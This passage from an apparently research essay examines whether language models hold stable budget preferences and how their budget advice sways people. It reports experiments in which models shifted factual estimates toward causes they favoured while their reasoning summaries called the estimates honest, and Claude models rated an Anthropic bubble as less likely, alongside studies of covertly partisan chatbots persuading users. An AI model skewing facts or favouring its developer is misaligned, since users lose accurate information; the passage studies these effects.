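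The measure can also be too lenient, because a completely flat sequence passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score with reasoning turned on, but its choices changed little from the bottom of a ladder to the top. Those choices could be coherent if the other statement was much more important, or the model may have mostly ignored the variation.

Other results from the same experiment suggest that the choices were quite orderly. A smooth rising curve fitted most sequences well, and knowing an outcome's step on the ladder helped to predict choices that the researchers had held back. *Utility Engineering* also tested its predictions on held-back choices, so its result doesn't rest only on how well it fitted the choices already used. Both studies seem to support the view that models have broad tendencies, but they differ on how precise those tendencies must be to count as values.

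Buchanan and Foster (2026) take a position in between in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They had twelve models choose between investment portfolios with different expected returns and levels of risk. Every model preferred clear improvements, such as a higher return with less risk, and cycles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) were rare. But adding an obviously inferior third portfolio changed the odds of choosing between the original two. On a scale where 1 means no effect, the models scored between 0.122 and 0.920, and GPT-4o scored 0.301. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not.

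A budget share is supposed to show how strongly a model favors a spending area, as well as where it ranks that area. A model could rank pensions above housing under many different prompts and still have no stable preference between giving pensions 15% and 40% of the budget.

Researchers could adapt the ladder test by describing Spain's housing shortage at seven levels of severity, keeping the rest of the prompt the same, and checking whether housing's share of the budget ever falls as the shortage gets worse. A steady rise would show that the share responds to need, but not that any particular percentage is the model's considered view.

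### When values affect factual answers

The test for ignorance assumes that a model reports its best estimate of current spending. That assumption may fail if the model favours one outcome, as Betley and colleagues show. They asked models to estimate hard-to-check quantities, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt said the user would donate to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other.

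The threshold was the model's own median answer without the bet, so a model unaffected by the bet should have answered on the good side about half the time. The researchers also swapped the two sides so that a general tendency toward high or low numbers wouldn't look like a moral preference. They measured bias as twice the difference between the share of answers on the good side and 50%. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, meaning about 90% of their answers were on the good side. GPT-5.6 had a bias of 0.16, or about 58%.

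In one example, the good cause would receive money if Claude Opus 4.6 estimated fewer than 40 million spots. In the summary of its reasoning, the estimate fell from 54 million to 48 million, then 41 million, and finally 36 million. The model repeatedly described its estimates there as honest and said that it should ignore the bet. Qwen and Gemini models more often acknowledged taking the donation into account.

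These experiments are stronger evidence that the answers are biased than that any particular value causes the bias. The bias was at or near its highest when the only consequence was that the user and a friend would have to run 200 metres naked. The models may have been trying to spare the user embarrassment, which is a different motive from supporting good causes. A low bias is also ambiguous, because a model may be more accurate or may value the outcome less.

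The giraffe question is artificial, but a more realistic one gave a similar result. A user who was thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was another company. GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google. Some models may have interpreted the question as partly about the named company, which would make some difference reasonable.

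These results are a reason for a budget study to ask the model for the current pension share in a conversation that mentions no proposal or policy decision. Otherwise, a model that favours housing might give an estimate that makes its own proposal look more reasonable.

The method could also provide a new test of priorities that doesn't require the model to divide a budget. In one version of the prompt, the government would move money from pensions to housing if the model's estimate of current pension spending was above 40%, and in another it would do so if the estimate was below 40%. A model that only reported what it knew should give the same estimate in both. If its estimates consistently shifted in the direction that protected pensions, that would suggest a preference for pensions.

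### A tendency under stated conditions

Betley and colleagues use "values" to mean preferences that follow a general principle, such as favouring outcomes that are good for the world. They don't claim that a model acts on these preferences in every context. The budget experiment doesn't show values even in this limited sense, because a low pension share could come from missing information or the length of a list rather than from a principle.

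A claim about how a model tends to allocate money under stated conditions is easier to defend than a claim about what it values. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave pensions between 24% and 26% in six runs with the 72-item Spanish prompt. This result shows a tendency under those conditions, but it does not show what caused the tendency or whether it would appear under others. Researchers can widen the claim by changing the conditions one at a time and reporting which changes leave the tendency intact.

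An official in Madrid who sends a similar prompt has reason to care about this tendency even if it doesn't reflect a value, because pensioners would lose just as much if it came from how the model handles numbers.

The cause does matter for deciding what to do about it. Adding the current accounts to the prompt should help if the model lacks information, and rewriting the category list should help if the model spreads money across the budget lines. If the model has a robust preference for other areas, both changes may fail, and she may need a different model or further training. Such training can work for a simpler preference. Buchanan and Foster trained an open-weight model toward chosen levels of risk aversion, and its portfolio choices closely matched the targets.

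## Effects of a model's budget advice on people

A model's budget priorities affect pensioners only if they change somebody's decision. An official could copy the model's allocation, ignore it or use it to adjust her own plan. Several experiments have tested how people respond when a model advises them on dividing money, but none seems to have used an ordinary model's division of a public budget.

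### Partisan advice to a mayor

The closest experiment is by Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They recruited 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans online and asked each to act as mayor and divide leftover city funds among public safety, schools, welfare and services for veterans. Participants entered four whole numbers that added up to 100 and sent them to a chatbot for feedback. After sending it three to twenty messages, they divided the money again.

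The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of a chatbot built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. Hidden instructions told the conservative version to answer as a "radical right US Republican" who wanted more money for safety and veterans, the liberal version to answer as a radical left Democrat who wanted more for schools and welfare, and the neutral version to answer as a neutral citizen. The instructions also told all three not to name their politics or give exact percentages. The researchers didn't tell participants that the chatbot might be biased.

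People moved money in the direction the chatbot favoured, even when its political leaning was opposite to their own. The table shows the average changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The p-values come from Dunnett's test, which compares each partisan group with the people who used the neutral model.

| Area | Democrats with the conservative model | p-value | Republicans with the liberal model | p-value |
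|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 (−9.0 to −2.4) | <0.01 | +5.0 (2.6 to 7.4) | 0.03 |
| Welfare | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.8) | 0.08 | +3.4 (1.7 to 5.2) | 0.06 |
| Public safety | +3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) | 0.13 | −6.6 (−9.3 to −3.9) | <0.01 |
| Veterans | +5.5 (3.0 to 8.0) | <0.01 | −1.8 (−4.4 to 0.7) | 0.60 |

In both groups, the average budget shifted by about 8.4 points out of 100. This shift is measured from before the conversation to after it, so some of it might have happened with any adviser. For example, Democrats gave safety 3.0 more points after talking with the conservative model, but this wasn't clearly different from the change among Democrats who talked with the neutral model.

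The differences from the neutral model were more consistent when people talked with a model from their own side, with p-values of 0.03 or less in all four areas for both parties. This may be because the neutral model drew people toward a more even budget. If so, some of the change in the table is a general move toward balance that a model sharing the person's politics would have prevented.

The way people used the chatbot probably contributed to its influence. In this task, 48% of participants asked for its opinion on the budget, while only 20% asked for facts. One Democrat objected that schools were already underfunded, but moved ten points from education to veterans after hearing more about veterans' needs. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in the persuasion techniques the three versions used, but the versions emphasised different considerations, such as security or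 fairness.

Noticing the bias didn't seem to protect people. About 54% of those who talked with a partisan model later said it was probably or definitely biased, and their budget changes did not differ significantly from other people's. This doesn't show that the effects were equal, because the sample may have been too small to detect a difference, as the researchers acknowledge. The researchers also asked about bias only after the conversations, so a person's reaction to the advice could have affected the answer.

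Knowing more about AI might help, but the budget results only weakly support this. Two of the eight tests had p-values between 0.05 and 0.10, and about one in ten would fall below 0.10 by chance alone.

The experiment shows that a model instructed to favour certain areas can change how people divide a budget within minutes. It didn't measure the effect of an ordinary model's own allocation, which might be less one-sided and would include exact numbers. It also didn't test whether the changes lasted, since participants gave their final answers immediately after the conversation. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán cite this experiment, but they didn't show anyone the budgets their own models produced.

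### Advice without instructions to persuade

Ordinary models may have much less influence on political opinions. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, recruited 1,500 people online and asked them four yes-or-no policy questions about gun control, immigration, health care and the police. For each question, they randomly chose whether the person would first discuss it with a chatbot. They used models that had taken strong positions on the topic in earlier tests.

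In the original version of the paper, people were 5 percentage points more likely to give the model's answer after talking with it. But they had to spend at least three minutes on each question that came with a chatbot, whereas they typically spent about 16 seconds on the others. Some of the effect could therefore have come from thinking about the question for longer.

In a revised version of the paper, Aldahoul and colleagues reach a different conclusion about ordinary conversations, in which the model had no instructions to argue for one side. They found no persuasive effect, and their confidence interval excluded even the smallest effect they had said in advance would be meaningful. They report an average shift of 3.5 points toward the model's position, but this comes from conversations in which the model was told to argue for one side. With those instructions, the model moved people by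 more than 10 points compared with ordinary conversations.

This is a good reason not to apply the results from partisan chatbots to ordinary ones, but it doesn't show that ordinary budget advice has no effect. Only 3.5% of messages in the original experiment asked for the chatbot's position, while about two thirds asked for information. People who want help with a budget seem much more likely to ask what the model would do, and an ordinary model may then give them a complete set of figures.

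### Advice that includes the numbers

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of advice in an experiment with 400 South Korean employees, who divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products. Participants could earn a bonus based on their portfolio's performance. After making a first choice, each saw one of two AI-generated portfolios and could revise their own. GPT-4 Turbo had produced the riskier portfolio and GPT-4o the more cautious one, both from the same product information that participants saw. Participants knew that the advice came from an AI system but not which one.

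To measure the effect, the researchers scored every final portfolio on a scale where 0 was the cautious recommendation and 1 was the risky one. The two groups' averages would have been about the same if everyone had ignored the advice, and 1 apart if everyone had copied it. The actual difference was about 0.37, so people's final choices reflected about 37% of the difference between the recommendations.

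About 81% of participants revised their portfolios. Of these, 95% moved toward the recommended portfolio, on average about halfway. Adding a short explanation to the numbers made no detectable difference. If the same holds for public budgets, models' justifications for each item may influence people less than the percentages.

Suppose officials responded to a public budget in the same way. Claude's pension share for Spain was 17.7 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's, so officials who saw Claude's budget would give pensions about 6.5 points more than those who saw GPT-4o's, or roughly $25 billion. This is only a rough illustration, because people may trust a model more on investment risk than on what the state owes pensioners, and because officials know existing budgets and face opposition when they cut them.

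Choi and colleagues had no group that revised its portfolios without advice, so they can show that the two recommendations had different effects, but not how far either one moved people from what they would have chosen anyway.

Another experiment, which used real money, did include a group that received no advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) had participants decide how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, others discussed it with another person, and the rest did not discuss it. According to the paper's full title, neither kind of advice "changes incentivised behaviour".

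The study began with 150 people in each group, enough to detect a difference of about a third of a standard deviation with 80% probability, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect. People in the advice groups also stated a preference before the conversation, and some may then have been reluctant to change it. The others made only a final decision. People probably also have firmer views about keeping their own money than about dividing a budget among twelve public services.

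### Groups dividing charity money

Public budgets are usually group decisions, and a model can influence a group without recommending a budget. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, studied 879 people in groups of three who helped allocate $7,200 in real donations. In each of three rounds, every member divided a budget among three charities, discussed it with the others by text for five minutes, and divided it again. Groups that agreed more had more influence on the final donations.

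In the larger of the two experiments, 225 groups each had one round without a model and two with Gemini 2.5 Flash as facilitator. In one facilitated round, the model summarised the discussion. In the other, it followed a list of principles, for example by asking for reasons when a group agreed too quickly. Neither approach significantly improved agreement, although groups already agreed so closely without a facilitator that there was little room for improvement. Participants still preferred having a facilitator.

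The model nevertheless seems to have changed where some of the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 points less with the principles-based facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Parisi and colleagues found a likely reason in the transcripts: the model often repeated splits that participants had suggested, which could give one person's unusual proposal more weight. This could happen even if the model had no preference among the charities.

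This evidence is less certain than the researchers' p-values of less than 0.001 suggest. They describe the analysis as exploratory, and it covered nine charities under two kinds of facilitation. Correcting for those 18 comparisons would raise a p-value of 0.001 to 0.018, which is still below 0.05. But the main text doesn't say whether the test treated each person or each group as one observation. Members of a group often gave almost identical answers after talking, and if the test treated them as independent, the correct p-value could be as high as about 0.06 instead of 0.001.

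The result still matters for budget committees because an official may not think of a summary as advice. A committee could check for this influence by having members record their preferred budgets before they consult the model, then comparing those budgets with the final decision.

### The missing experiment

To test whether a model's budget changes people's priorities, a researcher could randomly assign participants in Spain, for example, to see a budget the model produced without political instructions, the real budget or neither. Everyone would then divide the same total among the same areas. The group that saw neither budget would show what citizens choose without advice.

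The researcher would need to query the models again with a shorter list, so that the models' budgets cover the same spending as the official accounts. Because a model's answers can vary widely between runs, participants should see different runs.

For any area, the model's pull could be measured as

pull = (A − N)/(M − N),

where M is the model's share, A is the average share chosen by people who saw it, and N is the average share chosen by people who saw neither budget. Suppose the model gives pensions 15%, people without advice give them 30%, and people who saw the model's budget give them 26%. The pull is then (26 − 30)/(15 − 30), or about 27%. The same formula works for the real budget. It becomes unreliable when M and N are close, so the researcher should also report the differences in percentage points.

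Another group could see the model's numbers labeled as the work of human experts. If the result were the same, that would suggest the numbers matter more than their source. A separate group could discuss the budget with the model. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* is a useful comparison for this group.

In that 2026 study, some people discussed two investment funds with a model instructed to promote one of them, while others read flip cards arguing for a fund. A budget study could similarly compare a conversation with a written summary of the same points, without telling the model which areas to favour.

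Participants should divide the budget on the same day and again a few weeks later, without seeing the earlier figures. An effect that disappeared by then might still matter to an official who had to decide the same day, but it would be weak evidence of a change in priorities. Asking for a budget before showing any figures would make each person's change easier to measure, but might make people stick to their first answer. The researcher could ask only half of each group for a first budget and check whether this affects the result.

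The study would need about 250 people in each group to detect a 3-point difference between two groups with 80% probability, if people's pension shares had a standard deviation of 12 points. If there were three groups and 30% of participants did not return, the researcher would have to recruit about 1,080 people. A separate sample of budget officials would also be useful, because they know the accounts better than most citizens and are more likely to use a model's advice in an actual budget.
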